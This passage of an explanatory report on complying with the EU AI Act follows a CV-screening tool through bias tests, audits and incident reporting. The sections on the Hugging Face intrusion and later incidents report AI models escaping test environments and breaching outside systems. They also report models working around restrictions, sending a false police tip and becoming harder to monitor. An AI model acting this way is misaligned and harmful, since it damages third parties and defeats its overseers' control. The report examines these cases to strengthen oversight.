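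The company also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, because the AI Act sets no figure. A long-standing rule of thumb in the United States treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 24/30, exactly four-fifths, so the tool would barely pass even though the gap is very probably real.

Small samples are a more common problem. With 100 applications in each group, the same two rates would give an interval from −6 to 18 points, which is too wide to be of much use. Few employers have 1,000 past applications from older Polish-speaking women. A builder with several customers could combine their data if data protection law allows. It could also use artificial CVs, which show how the tool reacts to a difference but not how often that difference occurs among real applicants.

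To compare groups, the company needs to know who belongs to which. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion and health. The Omnibus added an Article 4a that lets builders use this specially protected data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The company may use it only if artificial or anonymous data would not be adequate, and it must restrict access, record why it needed the data and delete it afterwards. It must not pass the data to anyone else, so it should keep the group labels on its own computers when it sends CVs to a rented model. The permission also covers deployers, so the supermarket can run the same comparison on its own applicants.

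### Bringing in an auditor

An outside auditor can test the tool more credibly than its seller can. Davis and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where failures in how the aircraft's parts and crew worked together contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Aviation audits use independent auditors, follow a traceable process and test each requirement at the level where it applies. Under that last rule, an auditor would check whether the CV tool meets a fairness requirement by testing the whole tool rather than relying on the model's benchmark scores.

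Davis and colleagues looked for audits of this kind in AI. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that examined how an AI system's parts fit together or how it interacts with its surroundings. About two-thirds only proposed or discussed a method. Healthcare was the most common field, followed by hiring with only seven documents (12%). General-purpose, generative and multimodal systems made up 29%. The search ended in November 2024, so it misses two years in which companies built many more products on language models. Even so, a builder that wants such an audit will probably find many frameworks but few examples to copy.

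The review identifies three places where auditors should look, and all of them exist in the recruitment case:

- **Between components:** the part that reads CVs may drop the second page, so the model scores an incomplete CV correctly and still gives the wrong result.
- **Between the tool and its surroundings:** recruiters may read only the first ten names, although the instructions tell them to read the whole shortlist.
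- **Between systems:** a separate advertising tool may show the job mostly to young men, which changes the pool of applicants before the CV tool sees it.

A test of the model alone would find none of these faults. Davis and colleagues report that 57% of the responsible-AI measures in an earlier study targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Auditors also depend on the information they can get, so an auditor of the CV tool will face the same closed model as its builder.

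### Limiting what the tool does

If testing reveals a problem or costs too much, the company can make the tool do less. Punzi and colleagues note that a language model can extract information, compare it and score the applicant in response to a single prompt. Combining these steps is convenient for the developer but makes it much harder to show that the tool meets the requirements, because nobody can inspect the intermediate steps.

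Suppose the company lets the model answer only five yes-or-no questions about each CV, such as whether the applicant has a forklift licence. The tool accepts CVs in German and Polish, typed or scanned, and ordinary software ranks the applicants by fixed rules. This leaves 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations to test, compared with 50,000 in the estimate near the start of this report. Each CV tests all five questions, so 1,200 CVs, with 300 for each pairing of language and format, would test every combination 300 times. At five minutes per CV, one person could mark them in 100 hours.

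Narrowing the tool's task restores most of what made the bank's loan predictor easy to test. Each question has a correct answer, the range of inputs is fairly small, and a second tester with the same CVs and settings should get similar results. It also helps applicants, who have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them. An applicant can check and correct an explanation like "The tool found no forklift licence on your CV", but can't do the same with a score of 71.

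The company gives up some quality in return. Fixed rules will miss a good applicant whose experience fits none of the five questions, and a badly chosen rule can itself discriminate. Requiring five unbroken years of work, for example, would exclude many parents. The tool also remains high-risk because it filters job applications.

The restriction has to be part of the software. If the company adds a chat window, a recruiter can ask who would "fit in with the team", or which applicants are likely to leave within a year. The instructions may forbid such questions, but the model will probably answer them, and the company has tested none of the answers. The company could reduce the problem by logging the questions, reviewing a sample and blocking the worst kinds, but it would have to remove the chat window to return to 20 combinations.

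Risk is even harder to manage in agents with tools. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that rank candidates, conduct a first interview by chat, arrange meetings and write rejection emails. Such an agent can act on a mistake before anyone sees it. A hidden instruction in a CV could only distort the ranking in the simpler tool, but it might make an agent send an email.

Tests of an agent in one setting are also weak evidence of how it will perform in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. It lost money at first but did much better in Anthropic's offices with newer models and better oversight. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear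 boundaries and fairly stable risks when it goes on the market. They think the Act's performance measures, such as accuracy and consistency, are poorly suited to agents, because an agent can get most of its steps right and still do the job badly.

The company's contracts will not cover everything an agent uses either. Schnurr points out that an agent may call a web service for the first time while running, so the company has no agreement with the service's owner, who may not know that a recruitment tool is using it. The service's results can also change from one day to the next.

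Nannini and colleagues therefore advise builders to begin with a complete inventory of what the agent can do, which systems and data it can reach, and whom it can affect. They also recommend enforcing limits on its permissions outside the model. For the CV tool, this means giving the agent no password for the email system, which is safer than a prompt telling it not to send email. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its builder cannot trace does not currently meet the Act's requirements. An agent that only drafts emails for a recruiter to approve has a much better chance of meeting them.

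### Changing the model

If the developer will not help and the tool still performs badly, the company can look for another model. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for the German public sector on ten German-language datasets for summarising, answering questions and identifying topics. It also assessed hallucinations, energy use and how open each provider was. No model came first on everything, and size was a poor guide to quality. These were not recruitment tasks, but the results suggest that the company should try several models on its own CVs instead of buying the biggest one.

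An open model would provide more evidence. Punzi and colleagues list extra material a builder can get from one, including analyses of which features affected a score. They caution that open models are still hard to explain, and they cite studies in which closed models performed better. With an open model, the company could also keep the same version, but it might lose its right to documentation.

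The company has to rewrite its prompts and repeat the accuracy, bias and security tests for any new model. This takes much less work with the narrow tool, because the company can reuse the 1,200 marked CVs. The company would be sensible to test a second model in advance, so that a loss of access like Belo's does not force it to switch to an untested one.

### Complaining to the AI Office

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain to the AI Office about a model's developer. A complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions that the developer has allegedly broken and explain why. The downstream provider therefore needs dated copies of its requests to the developer and the replies. Preparing a complaint takes perhaps a few days, but complaining may also damage the provider's relationship with a supplier it cannot easily replace.

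The company should base its complaint on the documentation rather than the model's performance. Reading Polish badly breaks no rule, but a developer that knows about the problem and still gives customers no useful account of the model's limitations may be in breach of Article 53. The AI Office can investigate and order the developer to comply, but it will not repair the CV tool or compensate the company for a lost customer. A complaint could eventually lead to better documentation for everyone who uses the model, so it is worth sending even if the company has already moved to another one.

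The company will normally deal with a different authority about its own product. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities supervise the rest, including the CV tool. The company must meet its own duties even if a complaint about the model goes unanswered, so it should keep the tool off the market if it still lacks essential evidence in December 2027.

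### What people want from disclosures

Lawmakers wrote these disclosure rules with little evidence about what the recipients wanted. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI or put it into products, and 56 who work or advise on AI policy.

All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all assurance about accuracy and privacy. Builders were the most satisfied, but only 53% of them said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of users. If the samples were random, the 25-point gap between builders and users would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers recruited people through a paid survey website and their own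 contacts, and the builders were not necessarily companies that had requested documents under the AI Act.

The survey also covered 13 kinds of disclosure, including source citations, statements of a system's limits, benchmarks and independent audits. People rated the importance of each and said whether it was available in a tool they used. The gap between importance and availability was larger for users than for builders. However, the researchers left out everyone who answered "unsure" when they calculated availability. If 30 people say yes, 10 say no and 60 are unsure, availability comes out at 75%, although most of the group don't know whether the disclosure exists. A disclosure that people cannot find is not much use to them, so the true gap may be larger.

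In the survey's test scenarios, priorities changed with the situation. This fits the recruitment case, where the software company, the supermarket and the applicant each need different information. A single document for all three would probably be too technical for the applicant and too vague for the company.

There is less evidence on whether people use the information they receive. Smith and colleagues cite a study of data scientists using popular tools that explain a model's predictions. The tools' charts often gave them a false sense of security, and they trusted the tools too much, so even expert readers need to know the limits of a disclosure. Dalerci and colleagues report from their work with German public institutions that officials rarely choose a model through systematic evaluation. Officials often follow media coverage of new releases, or prefer a German model because they assume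 it is better at German. The researchers did not measure this, but their experience suggests that many buyers choose a model before reading its documentation.

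## Updating the record when new capabilities or failures appear

The capability statement for the CV model covers the March 2026 version when it is used on typed CVs with the published prompt and no tools. The statement could be accurate in April and misleading by September. By then, the developer may have released a newer version under the same name or connected the model to a search engine. One customer may have found a prompt that raises the score from 82% to 91%, and another may have fine-tuned the model and resold it. Recruiters may have started uploading photographs of handwritten forms, which nobody had tested.

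The developer makes the first two changes itself, so it can correct the record beforehand. It learns of the others only if it looks for them or someone tells it.

### Changes that require an update

Signatories to the Code of Practice have a weak duty to update ordinary documentation and a stronger updating duty for models with systemic risk. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out the weak duty, which applies only when information in the documentation changes. The documentation form has no field for test results, so a model could become much worse at reading Polish CVs and only the version details on the form would change.

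The safety and security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), contains the stronger duty. In the Model Report, the provider explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation.

| What has changed | Documentation for customers | Model Report, if the change undermines the case for acceptable risk |
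|---|---|---|
| The provider trains the model further | Version details and any affected entries | Update before releasing the change |
| The model gets new tools or more computing during use | Any affected entries | Update, before release if the provider makes the change |
| Someone finds a better way to elicit abilities | No field for this | Update |
| People use the model in new ways or products | Perhaps the list of uses | Update |
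| A serious incident or near miss occurs | No field for this | Update, even if it involved a similar model |

A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Including similar models is sensible because a provider can learn from its competitors' accidents.

The Code requires most of these updates within "a reasonable amount of time" rather than by a fixed deadline. Providers must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. They must also send a new report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Each update includes a changelog with the reasons for the changes. Customers have no right to see the changelog, although they would find it useful too.

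### When a new version is a new model

The European Commission treats the versions a provider develops after starting the large pretraining run as the same model. It chose this broad reading because developers merge, compress and distil models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and another begins.

A developer therefore cannot abandon the documentation by giving the next version a new name. But under the same rule, the ten-year period for keeping documentation does not restart with a new version, so if a model first went on sale in 2026, the record of a version released in 2030 could disappear in 2036. And if a developer first sold a model before August 2025, a version it releases today would seem to have until August 2027 to comply, just as the original model does.

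Customers usually cannot tell whether two versions of a model come from the same pretraining run, because developers may give different numbers to versions from one run and similar names to versions from different runs. The developer could solve this by giving each pretraining run an identifier and printing it beside every version that comes from that run.

### Telling customers about a change

The Code requires signatories to supply customers with the latest documentation but does not require them to announce changes. A customer that downloaded the documents in April may still be relying on them in September. Unless the customer has negotiated a notice period, it has to detect changes itself.

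It can do this fairly cheaply by running the same test again. Suppose the company has 1,200 marked CVs, and the tool handled 984 of them correctly in April (82%) but only 960 in September (80%). If these were two separate samples of CVs, the drop of 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 3.1 points and might well be chance. But they are the same CVs, so the company can count the ones whose result changed. Say that 36 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The 95% interval for the drop is

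(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

where *b* is the number of new errors, *c* the number of new successes and *n* the number of CVs. This gives 2.0 ± 1.1 points, so the tool has almost certainly got worse. Ordinary randomness in the model's answers would have produced about as many new successes as new errors.

The company should report the drop to the developer, which can check whether other customers have the same problem and publish a correction. A useful one might read:

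> The developer changed this statement on 14 September 2026 because the original did not cover scanned CVs. After a customer's report, the developer tested 300 two-page scans. The July 2026 version ignored the second page in 41 of them (14%, interval 10–18%), and the March version in 9 (3%, interval 1–5%). Customers who accept scans should send each page separately or stay on the March version, which will remain available until March 2027. The developer has not tested photographs or handwriting.

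The correction lists the affected versions and the date so that customers can work out which past decisions to review. It also keeps the old result visible.

### Finding uses that were not on the list

Developers can learn about unexpected uses from the model's users. The Code calls for developers of models with systemic risk to monitor them after release. The suggested methods listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, searches of social media and code repositories, and logging that preserves privacy. Providers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

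One published example of such logging is Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. They ran it on one million randomly chosen conversations with Claude, in four stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
3. A language model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. The system discards groups that come from too few people.
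4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio identified uses of Claude without researchers having to list the possibilities first. The largest groups were unsurprising, with web and mobile app development making up just over 10% of conversations, but Clio also found people asking about dreams, disaster preparedness and crossword clues. It also revealed that Anthropic's existing safety filters had missed some harmful content when users asked Claude to translate it. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy on about 19,500 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew.

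A study with fixed categories is better for measuring change. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify about 1.1 million sampled conversations without anyone reading them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in about a year. If a developer had tested ChatGPT mainly on office tasks at the start of that period, its record would have described a shrinking minority of use, even if the model had not changed.

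Neither method measures capability directly. A thousand conversations about tenancy law show that people ask the model about it, but not whether its answers are right, so the developer still has to write test cases for the new use and publish the result. To get closer to detecting failures, OpenAI has models search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the cause. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. However, this signal misses the many bad answers that don't upset the user, such as a recommendation to reject good job applicants whom the recruiter then never sees.

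Privacy limits what developers can find. OpenAI searches only conversations whose users' settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. Business customers often have contracts that keep their data out of such analyses, so the software company's CV rankings might never appear in one. Developers receive no data from models that people download and run on their own computers. Discarding small groups protects individuals but hides rare uses, and a dangerous new use will probably be rare at first. Developers can search separately for known kinds of abuse, but then they again need to know what to look for.

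### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". It sets no number of days. The Code supplies the numbers for its signatories:

| Rules | Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
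| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The European reporting periods run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and the provider must also report if it suspects involvement "with reasonable likelihood". California's run from discovery of the incident, and New York's from when the developer determines that one has occurred. All three therefore give a developer with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases,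 and to tell customers and users how to report problems.

A provider's first European report on an incident covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement and the response. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the evidence for at least five years.

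It is harder to determine which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but not hacking as such. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches but sets no threshold for their severity, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves open. California's definition is narrower. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a cybersecurity breach that exposes data but hurts nobody would probably not qualify.

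A developer that is unsure whether to report has some reason to do so, because the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The same article says that providers need to keep records before an incident happens, because the early signs are often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time the provider notices.

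### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models' hacking abilities when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was unreleased. The models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

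Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. By 28 July, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) put the number of other affected platforms at four.

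OpenAI seems to have notified the AI Office of the incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it did, and an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He may have been right about Parliament, since incident reports go to the AI Office and not to legislators. Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline depends on when it first suspected its own models.

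Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the case probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, so its provider already had reporting duties. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The Alliance's argument is persuasive for Sol, but it would not apply if only the unreleased model had been involved. The duty to report a break-in should not depend on whether the developer was running a released model alongside an unreleased one.

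Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that safety experts who investigated the incident found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. Küsters adds that the technical details presented in August showed many copies of the models sharing what they had found. An evaluator who tests one copy at a time would miss this ability, so it belongs in the record as a new capability as well as a failure.

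OpenAI's public account improved slowly. Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures in late July, and OpenAI published its full report only on 26 August. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. The Code also gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update the Model Report, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI did so because the full Model Report is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office later sent formal questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic, evidently because it wanted more than they had volunteered.

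### Incidents that came to light late

Several other cases took much longer to become known. The first two below come from Euractiv and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Information Age reported the third in November, and The Business Times the fourth in October.

| Incident in 2026 | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents used a German website as a makeshift forum | May | A report published on 4 September |
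| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry | May | Independent researchers, 11 September |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia | July | Anthropic detected and reported it about two months later |

When Euractiv wrote about the first two on 18 September, OpenAI had not filed a formal report with the AI Office on either. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. That reading is defensible because the Act says little about severity, but it leaves the AI Office to learn about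 lesser failures from outsiders. Reports of lesser failures are often useful because they can show a pattern before anyone gets hurt.

Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". None of the three sets of rules would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, because each requires reports only to its own authorities. They also don't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model has entered, although data protection or contract law might. This is a serious gap, because the victim is usually the one that can fix the vulnerability.

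On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune, most of them from May or June. Publishing them is an improvement, but a list on a company's website is not part of any model's documentation, so a customer has to find the list and work out which of the models it uses were involved.

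On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). On 9 October, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

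That suspension protects outsiders from Anthropic's tests but does not help a customer whose own product gives the model a web browser. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months when it sent the false tip. A company that lets the model fill in forms on job sites would need to know how often it submits them without permission, which versions do this, and whether telling it not to works.

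## Checking disclosures and measuring their effect

Nearly everything in a model's documentation comes from its developer, which has an incentive to leave out bad news. Anyone who checks the documentation has to consider three properties that are easy to confuse. Documentation is complete if it contains everything the law requires, true if someone who repeated the developer's tests would get much the same results, and useful if readers make better decisions with it than without it. A developer could truthfully complete the Model Documentation Form without mentioning its model's poor results on Polish CVs. It could also publish a specific figure for Polish that is wrong.

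### From a request to a fine

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as a sequence of increasingly severe steps. Suppose it suspects that the developer in the CV example is keeping test results from its customers:

1. **Request for information (Article 91).** The AI Office asks for the documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Here it might ask for every result on CVs, broken down by language.
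2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface, and even to source code. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk in order to investigate the risk, for example after a warning from its Scientific Panel of outside experts.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the developer to comply, which here would mean giving customers the results. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
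4. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 sets a single ceiling for fines, although some commentators describe a lower one for companies that withhold information. It covers breaking the rules, giving no answer or a misleading one, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a required measure. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The ceiling is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Above that, it is 3% of turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A fine for a late training summary is unlikely to be that high, because it must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

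Before demanding access or measures, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this approach with EU competition law and thinks it could produce results without years of litigation if the commitments are specific.

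Withdrawing a model from the market may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and is using a different one. Pandit would prefer that regulators specify what they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. Withdrawal also makes no sense for a model that was never on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how regulators' powers apply to models still in testing.

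### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* describes the requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation.

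A Commission spokesman said that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Soares reports that the Commission asked how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. It separately contacted providers that had not published a training summary. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

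Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the AI Office very cooperative before August. The office now seems to expect providers to have worked out whether the rules cover them, written their documentation and appointed a representative. Christoph had recommended starting with routine requests to everyone who signed the Code of Practice, because gaps might become accepted practice if the office waited for something to go wrong. The first round covered more than 30 companies, which is fairly close to that advice.

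The AI Office then pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that it had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

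By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not named the other recipients, so outsiders cannot tell who answered or how well. The lack of fines so far is not very informative. Christoph points out that when the EU's rules for very large online platforms took effect in 2023, the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

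### Reporting channels

Officials can ask better questions if people tell them where to look. The European Commission opened three channels for such information in August and promises to treat what it receives as confidential.

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider | Providers of AI systems or general-purpose models |
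| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | The provider of that model |

The rejected job applicant cannot use the Complaint Tool, because a national authority supervises the CV tool. A researcher who discovers that a developer has published no training summary doesn't fit any of the three rows either, but can still write to the AI Office. The omission is odd because outside researchers have done most of the public work of finding missing summaries.

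The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable one for finding false statements. Customers can see that a document is vague, but they would need an employee to tell them that the developer tested 20 variants of the model and reported only the best result. The channel's success will depend on whether employees trust the promise of confidentiality, especially on small teams where only three or four people could have known a particular fact.

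### What the AI Office is able to check

In July 2026, the unit with these powers had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each company that received a request in August, and the AI Office must also handle Model Reports and incident reports. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to expand the supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030.

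The AI Office has outside help from the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises on testing and evaluation. The registration form for the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models* has a section on applicants' experience with risk evaluations, so the AI Office seems to be looking for more expertise.

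Some checks need very few people. Suppose the developer claims 82% accuracy on CVs, and an official gives the same version of the model 100 new cases with the published prompt. If the claim were true and the new cases were equally difficult, the model would get 70 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time, so a score of 70 would be a good reason to demand the developer's test records. At five minutes per case, the marking takes about eight hours, and the official could do it as an ordinary customer without invoking Article 92.

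This works only if the developer has published a figure, along with the version, the prompt and a description of the cases. It does not work for claims about how the developer made the model, because nobody can tell from a model's answers how much computing its training took or whether the developer removed duplicates from the data. To check those claims, officials would need logs, invoices or an insider. Claims about dangerous capabilities are also hard to check, because a tester who fails to elicit an ability has not shown that the model lacks it.

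In an open letter that Uuk describes, three non-profits including Pour Demain similarly complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They argue that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. That seems right, because a developer risks little by giving vague answers if it expects nobody to check them.

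### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers outside government have measured disclosure since 2023. The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose model".) It scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 34 on the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

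Two researchers score each indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
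| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers compiled 6 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored only 14 points each. IBM satisfied every indicator on the resources used to build the model, and Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends largely on each company's choices, since the market neither forces companies to disclose nor prevents them from disclosing a great deal.

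The results on capabilities fit what earlier sections found in system cards. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed the overlap between training data and tests. Companies satisfied 69% of the indicators on acceptable use policies, but only 25% of those on how people use the model.

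A developer can sometimes earn a point without making the information public. For example, if it lacks a figure because it rents its computers, it can say so and name the company that has the figure.

### Why the average fell by 17 points

The 2025 edition used different questions and covered a different set of companies, so the fall from 58 to 41 in one year may not mean that developers became more secretive.

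Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the researchers had reworded, split or merged the other 36. The nine unchanged indicators can explain at most nine points of the fall, even if every company had satisfied all of them in 2024 and none in 2025. At least eight points must therefore come from indicators that the researchers replaced or altered. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of several capabilities, but Wan and colleagues thought it useless to say that a language model can do "text generation". The new indicator requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically trained for after pretraining, and seven companies did so. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology and policy changed.

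Participation fell too, from all 14 companies in the 2024 edition to only seven in 2025. The 2024 participants submitted reports disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The seven companies that submitted reports in 2025 averaged about 54 points, not far below the 2024 average, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged about 25. Some of that gap may arise because companies that expect poor scores have less reason to cooperate.

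Some companies do seem to have become less transparent, although 17 points is not a reasonable estimate of the change. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Four large companies submitted reports in both years and still lost points: Amazon lost 2, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. The changed indicators may account for the small losses, but probably not for all of Meta's.

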